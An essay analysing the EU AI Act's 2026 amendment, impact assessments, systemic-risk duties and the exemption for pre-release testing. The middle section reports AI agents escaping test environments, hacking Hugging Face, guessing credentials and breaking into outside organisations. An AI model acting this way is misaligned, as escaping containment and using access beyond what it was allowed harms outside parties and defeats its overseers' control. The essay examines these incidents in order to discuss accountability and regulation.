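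Some deployers also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. A city planning another system like Smart Check would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer that sorts CVs with AI would not, although its software is high-risk.

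The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most rules on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
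| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The official explanation, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the Act only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly gave more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

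Giving companies more time is reasonable when nobody has told them in detail how to comply. But the duties for general-purpose models apply even though the Commission hasn't requested standards for those models. The delay makes people such as job applicants wait for protections that the EU had already agreed to give them.

The amendment also relaxed the requirement that providers and deployers ensure their staff understand AI well enough. They now need only take measures to support that understanding. This makes compliance easier for small companies, but it weakens a duty meant to help the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

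Another change makes it easier for deployers to look for bias. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups equally requires data on people's ethnicity, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act gave special permission to use it to find and correct bias only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, because their actions can also cause bias, and to providers of other systems and models. It still applies only in exceptional cases, with strict safeguards.

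The new ban on making intimate images without consent matches duties to what providers and deployers each control. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The suggested safeguards include training a model to refuse, as well as detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Because a model can't tell whether the person in a picture agreed, providers of systems designed for intimate images must include a way to collect and demonstrate consent.

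### EU duties that depend on the model

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used enough computation. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk, whatever customers do with the model. A regulator can apply this rule before anyone has used the model, which is a big advantage if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. But the rule misses small models, even when many employers use the same one.

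The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, covers some of the context in which a model is used. Signatories must report how people have used a model and are expected to use it, including for developing or overseeing other models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

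Under the Code, the things that can contribute to systemic risk include a model's capabilities, but also its access to tools, how much people oversee it, how many people use it, how the developer releases it, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. In the risk formula, the number of users is part of exposure, while oversight and defences affect vulnerability. A developer that reported only what its model could do in tests would therefore not be following the Code.

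A developer can still answer most of these questions only in general terms. It may know that hospitals use its model, but not that one hospital's nurses have stopped checking the output. Also, only official standards can create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act, so signing the Code doesn't create one.

### When the harm comes before release

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in a security test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

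The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development done before a developer puts a model or system on the market or into service. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom, and developers need to find dangerous behaviour before customers do. But this exemption works well only if tests don't affect anything outside them.

The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising that report, says the lawyer Barry Scannell argued that the Act clearly doesn't cover testing and that treating an escape as putting an agent into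 service would be "a bit of a stretch". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why somebody should be responsible, but not why the Act applies. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to escape. Part of the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary, pre-approved testing with human participants, which has little in common with an accidental break-in.

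The Commission has a better argument for models that later go on sale. It told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An escape during testing could therefore be evidence that the developer had failed to assess those risks properly. This argument is much weaker for a model that the developer never intends to sell, such as the experimental model that broke into the Australian Medicare website. If the argument fails for such models, the law could cover a cautious company's finished product while leaving out a more dangerous experimental model from another company.

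A third possibility is that using a model inside the company counts as putting it into service. Pistillo, who wrote before these incidents, argues that it generally should count when the use takes place in the EU. A company whose staff give real work to an agent has gone beyond testing it. But an American company could reply that its staff had used the agent only in the United States, and the Commission might then have to show that someone had used the agent's output in the EU.

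The Act separately exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this exemption with EU chemicals law, where "scientific research" means small-scale work under controlled conditions. By that standard, an agent with poorly controlled internet access would be hard to defend as laboratory science. Pistillo doesn't think size can determine what counts as research, since some real science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

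California's Senate Bill 53 addresses part of the problem more directly by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. The EU could write a similar duty into its law instead of relying on a broad reading of "putting into service". That duty would also need to cover smaller harms, since a break-in at one company may be far less severe than a catastrophe.

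Even if the Act applies, the AI Office's powers to restrict a model's sale in the EU or order a recall do little about a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers could also simply say they had shut the model down. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems.

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission was still studying the companies' replies and had not concluded that either had broken the law.

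### Who has the duty and who has the information

NIST notes that people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often can't see or control the others. A legal duty therefore works best when the organisation it applies to has the information needed to fulfil it, or can demand that information from someone else.

| What somebody needs to know | Who usually knows | Who must act under the AI Act |
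|---|---|---|
| What a model can do and how it fails | Its developer | The developer, if the model is powerful enough |
| Whether staff have time to check the output | The organisation using it | That organisation, for high-risk uses, from December 2027 or later |
| Whether several employers reject the same people | Nobody, unless someone combines their records | No employer has to look beyond its own use |
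| Whether an agent in testing has harmed an outsider | The developer, if its monitoring works | Disputed |

In the first two rows, the party with the duty has most of the information it needs, but some has to come from the other party. A hospital needs to know how the software fails on patients like its own, and the software's maker needs to hear about failures at the hospital. The Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that include known limits, and requires deployers to report serious incidents. But the company that trained the underlying model may sell it to the software maker and never deal with the hospital.

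The problems caused by shared hiring software are harder to solve by giving any one company another duty, because no employer can see which applicants the others reject. A public body could combine the employers' records, but it would need access to a lot of personal information.

Regulators can fill some of the gaps by asking questions. The AI Office's first requests went beyond test scores to cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. But a regulator can't ask about an incident it has never heard of. According to Soares, OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. As with the Medicare breach, the organisation that knew most about the incident had a reason not to disclose it.

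### Do impact assessments change decisions?

An organisation can complete an impact assessment without changing its plans. The Act requires deployers to send the results of a fundamental-rights assessment to a public authority, but it sets no level of risk at which they must abandon the system.

Amsterdam's experience is mildly encouraging. The city piloted Smart Check despite objections from benefit recipients and outside advisers, but stopped because of the pilot's results. Measurements of bias in their face recognition software also led British police chiefs to make a change, but they reversed it a month later when it became inconvenient.

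These assessments were not done under the AI Act, and two cases are too few to show how often assessments matter. Regulators could learn more by asking organisations to record their plans before an assessment and any changes they make afterwards. They could also compare organisations that the Act treats differently. From December 2027, a city that sorts job applications with AI will have to assess the effects on people's rights, while a private company using the same software usually won't. If cities then start rejecting or modifying the software much more often than similar companies do, the assessments are probably making a difference.
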